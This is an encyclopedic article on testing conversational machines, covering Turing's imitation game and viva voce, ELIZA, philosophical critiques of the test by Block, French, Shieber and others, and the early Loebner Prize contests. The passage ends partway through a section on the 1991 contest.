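# Testing conversational machines: the Turing test, the Loebner Prize and oral examinations

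## What a conversation test consists of, and the test Turing proposed

A conversation test assesses a machine by talking with it, nearly always in typed text. The best known is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine does well in it if the people who question it take it for a human being. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on Turing's idea, ran from 1991 to 2019, and researchers now run similar experiments on language models. In other tests, an examiner knowingly questions a machine and marks what it can do, as a teacher examines a pupil. David Cohen and Ian Lane proposed such an oral exam in 2016 for dialogue systems, which are programs that converse with people, from the keyword-matching chatbots of the 1960s to today's large language models.

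The difference is whether the questioner wants to find out if the respondent is a person or if it can do a particular task. These questions can easily have different answers. A program with very little ability can seem human for several minutes, while one that multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly shows an ability that reveals it is a machine.

### The parts of a test

Every conversation test has a questioner, a candidate, a task, a rule for what counts as success, and a way of turning successes into a score. Some also have a comparator, a person whose answers the questioner compares with the machine's.

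| Part | Imitation test (Turing test) | Oral exam |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner | A judge, who does not know which party is the machine | An examiner, who knows that the candidate is a machine |
| Candidate | A machine that answers as a person would | A machine that answers as well as it can |
| Comparator | A real person, the human comparator | None needed |
| Task | Hold a conversation | Show a named capability and answer follow-up questions |
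| Success | The judge takes the machine for the human being | The answer meets the examiner's standard |
| Score | How often judges make that mistake | Marks, item by item |

An imitation test is unreliable without a human comparator. A judge might call everyone human, or everyone a machine, whatever they type, and only the judge's verdicts on real people would reveal this.

A conversation test can compare a machine with a human in two ways. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and must decide which is the human. The machine's score is its win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50 percent. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner, either a machine or a person, and decides whether that partner is human. This test measures how often judges call the machine human and how often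 they call real people human, and the first rate means little without the second.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he found hopelessly vague, with one that people could settle by experiment. He began with a parlour game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a judge (C, whom Turing called the interrogator), who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly. Asked about the length of his hair, he might say that it is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best strategy was to answer truthfully, but noted that insisting she is the real woman would not help, since the man can type the same thing.

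Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing's replacement question is whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman played.

That wording contains a scoring rule. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers, points out that the man-and-woman game supplies the baseline. If judges misidentify the players in 30 out of 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine that causes 30 mistakes in 100 games has matched the man, even though the judges still identify it correctly most of the time. Turing gave no figure for how well men do at this pretence, so his criterion sets no numerical pass mark. He also didn't specify how long a game should last or how many games a machine must play. Many later readers ignore the man-and-woman game and require the machine to reduce judges to 50 percent accuracy, the same as guessing, which is a simpler standard and may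 be a harder one.

Turing was also imprecise about whom the machine should imitate. On a literal reading, the machine takes the role of a man pretending to be a woman, and some commentators have understood the test that way. But later in the same paper Turing restates the question with a digital computer as A and "the part of B being taken by a man". Copeland thinks it rather unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate women in particular. He seems right, since in a radio discussion two years later Turing described a machine that has to pretend to be a man, with no woman involved. Present-day experiments follow this reading, and both the machine and the comparator try to convince the judge that they are the human.

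The players communicate in writing, ideally by teleprinter, a typewriter linked to another by wire. Turing wanted to separate a person's physical capacities from their intellectual ones. He wrote that he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He admitted only digital computers as candidates, though he wanted to allow for working machines whose builders could not satisfactorily explain how they worked.

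The judge may raise nearly any subject in text, and Turing gave three sample questions. The judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the reply is "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." The judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and after about 30 seconds receives 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. The judge describes a chess position and after 15 seconds receives a correct checkmate. All three replies are good evidence of humanity, but an examiner would mark the chess answer right, the sum wrong and the sonnet reply an evasion, meaning a reply that keeps the conversation going without answering the question. Turing did not comment on the wrong sum, but later in the paper he explained that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

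Turing saw that the test could be unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a machine would do badly, he observed, because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that the man cannot think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does", and lose the game because of that difference. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play well. He therefore treated success as some evidence of thinking, without claiming that a machine which fails cannot think.

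### The criterion and the forecasts

The most quoted numbers in Turing's paper come from a prediction, which he never called a pass mark. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) is among the works that distinguish this prediction from the criterion. The distinction is justified because a judge who guesses blindly is right half the time. A machine that held judges to 70 percent would have made real progress at the game, but they could still tell it from a person fairly well.

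Turing predicted that computers would deceive the judge at least 30 percent of the time. Copeland, introducing Turing's 1952 radio discussion, cites writers who reversed the figure and reported a prediction of 70 percent.

In that discussion, which the BBC recorded on 10 January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," Turing replied. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites the exchange to argue that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the turn of the century. This is slightly too simple, because in a broadcast of May 1951 Turing had thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult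 to guess" whether a man or a machine was replying. His estimates varied, and they may have been for different tests, since five minutes with an average judge is a much easier test than Newman's unrestricted questioning.

### One hidden party instead of two

The 1952 broadcast also changed the format. A jury replaces the single judge, and its members question one hidden party at a time, which makes this a two-party test. The machine succeeds if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jurors. They may say anything to it, and may even accuse it of only pretending to be a man. The machine may use tricks, such as waiting before it answers or making spelling mistakes.

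Turing worried that jurors who questioned only machines would say "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. He therefore proposed that each jury judge many times, sometimes with a real man answering. Copeland thinks this is not enough, because jurors who are determined not to be fooled will still lean towards "machine". He cites interviews with PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote to simulate a paranoid patient. The questioners made five mistakes in ten interviews, and in four of the five they mistook a human for the computer. Ten interviews are too few to establish much, though Copeland found the same bias in a Loebner contest. A three-party test prevents the judge from answering "machine" every time, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two partners is human and has to name one.

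The judges' bias need not always be against the machine. It depends on how suspicious they are, and people who have not been warned about machines may take a program for a person without questioning it.

Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines. For an earlier version of the test, which consisted of chess games, he had asked for a "rather poor" player. An expert might recognise a machine by some technical sign that has no bearing on how well it converses. But a layman is less likely than an expert to notice when an answer is empty.

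### The viva voce

One passage of the 1950 paper describes an oral examination, though Turing presented it as the same game. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, since we have no access to other people's feelings either. In practice we question them. He wrote that the game "with the player B omitted" is often used under the name viva voce, the British term for an oral examination, to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

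Turing illustrated the point with an imaginary examination of a machine that has written a sonnet opening with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner first suggests that "a spring day" would do as well or better. The machine correctly answers that it wouldn't scan, because the line would be a syllable short. A machine could give this answer using a rule for counting syllables.

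The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which has the right number of syllables, so the machine can object only to its meaning. It answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner asks whether Mr Pickwick, the genial old gentleman of Dickens's novel, reminds the machine of Christmas, and it says that he does, in a way. The examiner uses this answer to challenge the previous one, arguing that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The machine replies that the examiner cannot be serious, because "a winter's day" in such a line means a typical one and Christmas is special.

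The method is powerful because each question after the first depends on the previous answer. Turing noted that Jefferson's dismissive phrase "an easy contrivance" would fit a machine that merely played a recording of somebody reading a sonnet. Such a machine could recite the poem but could not respond when the examiner countered the reason just given for an answer. Turing invented the dialogue, and no machine of his day could have taken part in it, so it shows how one might examine a machine but not how well a machine would do.

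Turing treated the viva as the imitation game with one player missing, and in the 1951 broadcast he again imagined "something like a viva-voce examination", typewritten, to see whether anyone could tell man from machine. But a real viva differs from the game in other ways. The examiner already knows the candidate is human, and he usually knows the subject well, whereas Turing's jurors were to be laymen. The candidate succeeds by giving answers that are, in Turing's words, "satisfactory and sustained". The reply about the Forth Bridge, which works in the imitation game, would fail a candidate in a viva on poetry.

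### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

ELIZA, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first to show the gap between these two standards. Weizenbaum (1966) described how it held typed conversations like a psychotherapist and explained how little this required.

ELIZA scans a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. As it scans, it swaps pronouns and similar words, so that "I" becomes "you" and "my" becomes "your". Some keywords outrank others. For example, in "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so the program replies with a question about whom in particular the user is thinking of. The program tries the templates that belong to the highest-ranked keyword until one fits. The template cuts the sentence into pieces, and a rule paired with that template builds the reply from some of those pieces and a stock phrase.

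Suppose a user types "I am nervous about my exam". After the swaps the program holds "you are nervous about your exam". A template finds "you are" and cuts off whatever follows, and the rule puts "How long have you been" in front of the remainder. The reply is "How long have you been nervous about your exam". It sounds attentive, but a user who typed "I am a teapot" would learn that ELIZA wishes to know how long he has been a teapot. If the user goes on to type "What is seven times eight", the keyword "what" can trigger "Why do you ask". If he then supplies the answer himself, "Fifty-six", the sentence contains no keyword at all and the program falls back on a remark such as "Please go on". (The user has to do without question marks, because the MIT computer system read that character as a command to delete the line.)

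Weizenbaum had his program play a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask basic questions without appearing ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users likewise take the program's evasions for technique, and they supply the knowledge and insight it lacks.

Most dialogue systems today use a large language model instead of such hand-written templates. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings are adjusted using enormous amounts of text until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. It composes a reply to the whole conversation so far by predicting one fragment after another. Developers train it further on examples and people's ratings to make its replies useful.

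Some people reacted strongly to ELIZA's replies. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Eliza Effect* defines the ELIZA effect as people's tendency to attribute humanlike intelligence, emotion or consciousness to a system that only follows programmed patterns. The best-known case concerns Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016) repeats this story from the philosopher Ned Block. According to Envisioning's *Eliza Effect*, she had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for months and knew what it was, so the effect can occur even in people who know they are not talking to a person.

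Weizenbaum reported that some other users did mistake ELIZA for a human and were very hard to convince otherwise. He called this "a striking form of Turing's test", but gave no numbers and asked what experimental design would make it rigorous. Lane, Hay and colleagues, who got the original code running again in December 2024 after its rediscovery in an archive, go further in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) and call ELIZA the first program to embody Turing's test directly. That is generous, since nobody had appointed judges, hidden a human for comparison or kept score. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant the program as a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation with a machine, not as an attempt to pass such a test.

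For Weizenbaum, the crucial test of understanding, "as every teacher should know", is whether the subject can draw valid conclusions from what he hears, not whether he can continue a conversation. ELIZA could not meet that standard because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. Weizenbaum imagined a better program that could take a man's statement that he is not married, connect it with his later mention of his wife, and infer that he might be widowed or divorced. Turing's examiner tests the same ability to combine two statements and draw a conclusion when he asks about Mr Pickwick and Christmas. Weizenbaum added that the program's objective would first have to change. ELIZA was designed to conceal its lack of understanding, but a program that is to learn from the people it talks to has to reveal what it has not understood so that they can correct it.

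## What passing or failing an imitation test can prove

Some of ELIZA's users took it for a person, but nobody concludes from this that ELIZA could think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether a machine can reach a given score from the conceptual question of what we should conclude if it does. One way to approach the conceptual question is to look for the test's errors, as we would with a medical test, since an intelligent machine may fail and an unintelligent one may pass.

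Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, expected human judges to make both errors. Some would reject a genuinely intelligent machine because its style of thought seemed mechanical, and others would accept a mindless one because they are easy to fool. He thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its questioners are. (By "intelligent" Block meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else, and the word has that sense here too.)

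### Intelligent machines that would fail

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, tells a parable about a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight and fail. Moving through the air would include a thrown pebble, staying up for hours would include a balloon, and having wings and feathers would include a penguin. So they watch a seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and they certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which. This test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, so it is a test for flying like a Nordic seagull. French thinks the imitation test is likewise a test for thinking like a human being.

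His argument depends on what he calls subcognitive questions, whose answers reveal the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. The judge first polls a sample of people. For instance, she asks them to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. "Flugblogs" gets low ratings because it reminds people of "ugh", "blob" and "bog", while "Flugly" gets high ones because it sounds like "snuggly" and "cuddly", and because even "ugly" can be endearing in a toy. A machine can't look these words up, since they don't exist. The judge then asks both candidates 50 or 100 such questions and picks as human the one whose ratings are closer to the averages from her poll.

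Banning invented words wouldn't help the machine much. The judge could still ask it to rate dry leaves as hiding places or radios as musical instruments, and no definition of dry leaves mentions children hiding in them. French doesn't think anyone could ban subcognitive questions as a class. Turing's own questions about a line of Shakespeare draw on the same associations, and the questions left after a ban, such as what the capital of France is, would hardly test intelligence. French imagines a person exactly like us except that his eyes are on his knees. Cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers would all be different for him, and a careful judge could detect this in his answers, though he would be no less intelligent. A decade later, in *Peeking behind the screen*, French still considered Turing's original test too hard and too human-centred to be a reasonable test of general intelligence.

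French also predicted that only something that had experienced the world as we have could pass. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied with a program that had no body and no experience. It counted how often words occurred together on some 350 million web pages and used those counts to produce human-like answers to a sample of French's questions. It did badly on other simple questions of the same kind, because these counts don't show how two things are related. Large language models get far more out of text than Turney's program did, and in experiments published in the journal PNAS in 2026, judges picked one as the human more often than they picked the real person. This refutes French's prediction for ordinary judges with a few minutes to spend. The judge French described, who arrives with a hundred polled answers, would be much harder to fool.

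A machine can also fail by performing better than a person. Turing noticed that it would have to fake mistakes in arithmetic. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, think this makes the test a harmful goal for research. A machine built from AI's actual successes would be extremely fast and accurate at some things and oddly inept at others, and its builders would have to spend their time disguising both. Hayes and Ford compare this work to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. In a three-party test, the machine must also persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine, and they write that the result would be "an artificial con artist".

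The standard reply to these objections is essentially Turing's, that passing the test is sufficient evidence of intelligence, but a machine could be intelligent and still fail. The islanders in French's thought experiment say the same about their radar test for flight, and French accepts that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent.

It is a good reply, but it means that a failure doesn't show whether the machine is intelligent, and until recently nearly every result was a failure. The judges' reasons could supply some of the missing information. It matters whether a machine gave itself away by multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly or by forgetting what the judge had said a minute earlier, but a win rate counts both simply as losses. The reply also doesn't answer Hayes and Ford's complaint, which is about what people build when they treat the test as a target.

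### Unintelligent machines that would pass

A better judge would have caught ELIZA. Block wanted a harder case, a machine whose answers are good and which still has no intelligence.

Block describes a machine that could reply sensibly to anything a judge typed for an hour, just by searching a collection of stored conversations. The number of conversations two people could type in an hour is unimaginably large but finite, because there are only so many words and people type only so fast. A team of programmers would go through them all and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible throughout, giving that party the personality of Block's Aunt Bertha to make the replies convincing. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with those three lines and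 types the fourth. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it, so his criticism does not apply to every program. If the Aunt Bertha machine makes a clever pun, however, somebody on the team thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant moves are no evidence of his own skill at chess.

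*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) contrasts two views of intelligence. Some philosophers think it is like a cold. A boy who wants to miss school can cough and complain without being ill, because having a cold means having the germ, not just the symptoms. Others think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. Nobody can fake an hour of perfect Italian, because speaking it that well is what fluency is. Block's machine is meant to show that intelligence is at least partly like a cold, and that how a machine produces its answers can matter as well as what the answers are.

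Shieber agrees that we can conceive of such a machine, but he argues that it could not exist and that a short conversation is enough to rule it out.

#### How large the table would have to be

Shieber assumes that written English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. This is much less than the alphabet would allow, because most strings of letters are not English. A judge could then plausibly type about 2ⁿ different things in n bits. The lookup table must have an entry for each, so every additional bit doubles its size.

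Physics limits how much any machine can store. According to the holographic principle, the information a region of space can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume, and Shieber reports a resulting limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole accessible universe. Even at one bit per entry, a table with an entry for every possible n-bit conversation would reach that limit when 2ⁿ = 10¹²⁰. That makes n about 400 bits, or about 80 words at five bits per word.

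The table below repeats the calculation for the other limits that Shieber discusses. He uses a speaking rate of 200 words a minute. Turing's judges type, so the last column assumes 40 words a minute.

| Storage limit | Bits (n) | Words | Time to speak | Time to type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁰ bits, from the number of quantum states in the universe | 299 | 60 | 18 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| 10¹²⁰ bits, from the holographic principle | 399 | 80 | 24 seconds | 2 minutes |
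| 10²⁰⁰ bits, Shieber's deliberately crude upper bound | 664 | 133 | 40 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, in case the crude bound is far too low | 3,986 | 797 | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |

Shieber's own figures for 10²⁰⁰ bits are 670 characters, 140 words and less than a minute, so he has rounded up slightly. A typed test has to last longer than his spoken one, and longer still because only the judge's words count towards n. What the judge has typed so far determines the machine's replies, so they need no branches of their own. The table would still be too large to store. If a judge types 100 words, or 500 bits, a store of 10¹²⁰ bits has room for about one in 10³⁰ of the things she might have typed.

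#### From a few conversations to a general ability

The argument so far has a gap, because the machine only has to answer what the judge actually types, and a table of answers for one conversation known in advance would be short. Shieber therefore has to show that good answers to a sample of questions are evidence that the machine could answer the rest.

Stuart Shieber's "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose someone claims to know that two huge networks differ in structure, and you can't check this yourself. You secretly pick one of the two, scramble the labels on its points and ask which network it came from. If the networks differ, the claimant can tell. If they have the same structure, the scrambled copy fits both and the claimant can only guess, so he passes one round half the time and k rounds with a probability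 of 1 in 2ᵏ. Adding rounds makes the chance of error as small as you like, though the result is never a proof in the ordinary sense.

Shieber says that a machine has a general ability to converse if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible cases. To pass his test, it must do so in three quarters of the cases the judge tries. The chance that a machine without the ability passes a test of k independent trials is then less than e^(−k/16). For 100 trials this is about 1 in 500, as he says. For 300 he gives 1 in 10¹⁰ and says one could test a population the size of humanity without expecting any false passes. But his formula gives about 1 in 140 million, which would allow about fifty false passes among seven billion candidates. Reaching 1 in 10¹⁰ would take around 370 trials. His argument still holds, because the chance of a false pass shrinks exponentially as trials are added.

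McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, raises a different objection to Block by asking where the table came from. If scientists had an intelligent program, they could run it in advance on every possible input and store the results. The table would then be an optimised version of that program, and McDermott sees no reason to deny it any mental states we had granted the original. He also points out that Block's machine would have to store timing as well as words, since Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. His argument assumes that an intelligent program is possible, which some of Block's readers would dispute. Shieber's argument needs only physics and statistics, and it is enough for anyone who wants to use the test in the actual world. Block can still say that if we can even conceive of his machine,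 giving good answers is not the same as being intelligent, and Shieber doesn't deny this.

#### What the size argument does not touch

Shieber's reply rules out giant lookup tables, but nobody has ever entered one in a contest. The programs people enter are compact, and they can pass by pleasing weak judges. Many people accept an evasion, and real judges tend to start with the same few topics. With such judges, Shieber cannot assume that the judge recognises a sensible answer or that the questions are a fair sample of everything one could ask. A program with thousands of stored replies about the weather, the weekend and where it grew up may cover most of what a bored volunteer will type in five minutes, even though it covers a negligible part of all possible conversations.

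Published transcripts give their readers even weaker evidence. In an interactive proof, only the person who chose the questions has reason to be confident in the result, because an outsider can't know that she chose them freely. Shieber applies this to demonstrations of conversational programs. If the questioner sticks to a line of conversation she knows the program handles well, the transcript looks just like an honest one.

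### Finding no difference

Hayes and Ford compare the imitation game to designing an experiment to detect nothing, a mistake that psychology students learn to avoid. Textbooks call this "confirming the null hypothesis", where the null hypothesis is the assumption that two things do not differ. An experiment can give good grounds for rejecting that assumption, but if it finds no difference, there may be none, or the experimenter may not have looked hard enough. A machine passes the imitation test when judges find no difference between it and a person, so the same two explanations are possible.

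Part of the problem is the number of games. Suppose that a machine's true win rate in three-party games is 45 percent, so judges do slightly better than chance against it. The experimenter will declare it distinguishable from a person if its score is so low that a machine with a true rate of 50 percent would do that badly only 5 percent of the time. If he wants an 80 percent chance of catching the machine, the number of games he needs is

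n ≈ [(1.645 × 0.500 + 0.842 × 0.497) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 616,

or about 620. Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5 and 80 percent, 0.500 and 0.497 are the standard deviations of a single game at the two win rates, and 0.05 is the gap between them. With 100 games he would miss the difference about three times in four. A machine with a true win rate of 30 percent is much easier to catch, and fewer than 40 games will do.

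If "no significant difference" counts as a pass, a machine that judges can tell from a person is more likely to pass the fewer games it plays. The experimenter should instead decide in advance how large a shortfall from a 50 percent win rate to ignore, say five percentage points, and pass the machine only if the results rule out a larger one. This takes more than 600 games, even for a machine whose true rate is exactly 50 percent, and the games should come from many judges, since one person's games tend to resemble each other. A win rate clearly above 50 percent avoids the problem because it is itself a significant difference. But it is an odd result for an imitation, since it means the judges can tell the machine from the person and are labelling them the wrong way round.

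Playing more games doesn't solve the other problem, which is that the result depends on what the judges know to look for. Hayes and Ford illustrate this with Turing's man-and-woman game. Sociolinguists had found that American women use a wider range of colour words than men, and tend to say "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man says "red". A judge who knows this has a clue that other judges lack, and nobody can say how many more such clues there are. Ten thousand games with uninformed judges would show only that uninformed judges can't tell the man from the woman. Judges also learn over time, and by the Loebner contests any resemblance to ELIZA gave a program away at once. A pass is therefore relative to the judges of a particular time, and the same machine might fail a few years later.

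Hayes and Ford add that the game can detect only complete success and so can't guide research, a criticism that the computer scientist Paul Cohen also made in 2005. This seems overstated, because a machine whose win rate rises from 10 to 40 percent has made progress. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also notes that experimenters can make the game easier or harder by choosing human comparators of a different age or linguistic ability. However, a win rate doesn't show the builder which answers were bad.

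### What the defenders have right

Most of these objections are to the idea that passing proves intelligence. The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that we treat passing as good inductive evidence instead, which can be strong even though later evidence can overturn it. We see a machine answer sensibly many times, infer that it generally can, and look for the best explanation of that ability, which in people is that they think.

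Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a computational procedure explains a machine's behavior better than intelligence does. Moor replied that intelligence explains it at least as well. The two explanations may not compete. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, observes that if someone asked what he was doing, "firing neurons" would be a true answer, and so would "writing an essay."

Moor's reading fits the errors above rather well, since it makes the value of a pass depend on which other explanations the experiment has excluded. Repeated games exclude luck, and Shieber's calculation excludes the giant table. Excluding a program that merely pleases weak judges requires better judges. No behavioural test, including this one, would persuade a philosopher like John Searle, who holds on principle that manipulating symbols can never amount to thought.

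Daniel Dennett thought that passing could be very strong evidence of thinking. In a 1985 chapter he called the test, as Turing had conceived it, "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking", and challenged anyone to improve on it. He reasoned that a demanding questioner who is free to choose the questions can probe almost anything. Turing's three sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess, and a judge who is allowed to follow up can ask why the poem fails or what the losing side should have played. A machine that handles such questioning well must be able to do many things the judge never asked about.

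*Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a post to an AI mailing list, summarised the chapter and noted Dennett's view that people had misunderstood and misused the Turing test. Dennett compared it to a quick test for a great city, such as whether a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra there on a randomly chosen day. A city with an orchestra will almost certainly have much else to offer, but the orchestra test stops working if a small town hires forty musicians to pass it.

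The defence is weak here because builders of conversational programs know about the test. *The flawed Turing test* describes a hypothetical AI designed to track rats across a city. If it passed a Turing test, we would be astonished and could reasonably conclude that it was intelligent. The same score is much weaker evidence when every part of the system was designed to pass the test. How much weaker depends on the judge, since it is easier to prepare a system for small talk than for the questioner Dennett had in mind.

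Another advantage of the imitation test is that the judge doesn't know whose answer she is reading. If she did, she would find it hard not to treat Turing's wrong sum as a slip when it came from a man and as a defect when it came from a machine. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen for the same reason. *Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to Turing's paper, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it easy to see whether the ball went in. This comparison makes the test seem a little more reliable than it is, since the net is the same for every player but judges differ. Still, blind comparison protects a machine from people who have already decided that machines can't think. An examiner who knows that the candidate is a machine gives up this protection, unless somebody else marks the answers without knowing where they came from.

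### The positions on language models

Language models have turned these arguments into a practical dispute. Rapaport finds that some people believe the models have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, some that they have passed but are not intelligent, and some that they have not passed. He traces much of the disagreement to two ways of judging, which he calls "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", terms borrowed from Dennett.

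Rapaport calls the judge in a friendly conversation credulous. This judge is an ordinary person who has a simple exchange with the model, implicitly compares it with other ordinary people, and either can't tell it from a human being or doesn't care to try. Rapaport calls the aggressive prober incredulous. This judge is an expert who runs a sophisticated experiment to find whatever the model lacks, and implicitly compares it with an ideally intelligent human being. Rapaport thinks language models have clearly passed with the general public and have so far failed with most experts. He would therefore rather ask whether any system has consistently passed many such tests before many judges, and rejects the question of whether language models have passed "the" Turing test.

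Rapaport lists 18 things that an incredulous judge might look for, among them planning its own actions, remembering earlier conversations, revising beliefs, caring about truth and having a model of the world. Some of the list has dated quickly. He writes that there is no evidence that language models can make plans for their own actions, but agents built on them now work through software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. He allows that the models may already do some of the things he says they don't do.

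The larger difficulty is that his incredulous judge is no longer conducting an imitation test. Plenty of people seldom revise their beliefs and are careless about truth, and nobody would take them for machines because of it. A judge who fails a candidate for such faults is marking it against a standard, as an examiner does. Rapaport nearly says this himself when he remarks that the tests language models undergo are typically viva voce, without a human comparator.

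Rapaport concludes that Turing's test was about how people would react to a computer that seemed intelligent, not about what intelligence is. He draws on the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who holds that a machine thinks if judges in the game respond to it as a thinking thing. Rapaport compares this to a televised cooking competition, where the dish the judges prefer wins and there is no independent standard of cookery. If that is right, a false pass is hardly possible. Block's question about gullible judges then becomes serious again, since the same program would be intelligent before one jury and not before another.

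Rapaport responds by asking how far we should trust the models instead of what they are, and on that question he sides with the skeptics. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI overview described Grier as a comedian and actor who was also a professor at George Washington University, working on science and technology policy. Rapaport was rather impressed until he checked and found that the actor and the professor are two different men.

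## The Loebner Prize: rules, scoring and results, 1991 to 2019

Turing left many details of his game open, so anyone who wanted to run it as a contest had to write the rules first. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman whose company made brass fittings and roll-up disco floors, provided the money to do this. He had once planned to write a conversational program, and in *Why a Loebner Prize* he recalls realising that even if it could pass Turing's test, he would have nowhere to prove it. He also hoped to see "total unemployment", with machines eventually doing all the work.

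According to the prize's web page, *The Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence*, Loebner reached an agreement in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a Massachusetts research centre for behaviourist psychology. Robert Epstein, the centre's former head, organised the first contest. Daniel Dennett chaired the committee that wrote the rules, and Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of ELIZA, was a member. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) reports that they spent almost two years planning the contest. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation contributed $80,000.

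Loebner required that the contest take place every year and that a prize be awarded whenever there was at least one entry. He wanted entrants to know that they were competing against each other, "not against someone's idea of the perfect program". The yearly prize therefore went to the most human-like program entered, however bad it was, and winning it never meant that a program had passed the Turing test.

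### The contest of 8 November 1991

The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston. The committee believed that no existing program had any chance in an unrestricted conversation, so it limited judges to one declared topic per terminal and required them to talk as they naturally would with another person, without "trickery or guile".

These rules were hard to apply. Before the contest, the committee and the referees considered asking whether a judge might say the same thing to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, a question about whether the city had any zoos would be acceptable, but "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" would be a trick. One referee wanted to exclude a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo because it was not strictly about the city. During the contest, a judge asked the human comparator whose topic was Shakespeare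 why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees worried about whether to allow this, the comparator replied "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare.

The organisers recruited judges and comparators through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computing. Turing had also wanted laymen as jurors. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) reports that forty people applied and that the interviewers had prospective judges type to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires connecting it to anything. When asked whether they had been talking to a human or a computer, more than half of the applicants said a human. One judge, Rose-Ann San Martino, told Seibel that she assumed each partner was "human until proven computer".

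Ten judges were to question six programs and four human comparators for about fifteen minutes each. Three of the five computers set up for the comparators failed to connect to the judges' room, and after almost two hours of attempted repairs the committee went ahead with only two comparators. It also cut each conversation to about seven minutes so that reporters could meet their deadlines. The programs' topics included burgundy wines, dry martinis, problems in relationships and "whimsical conversation". One program played a seven-year-old girl. The two remaining humans, Cynthia Clay and Lisette Gozo, talked about Shakespeare and women's clothing.

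#### The ranking and the line

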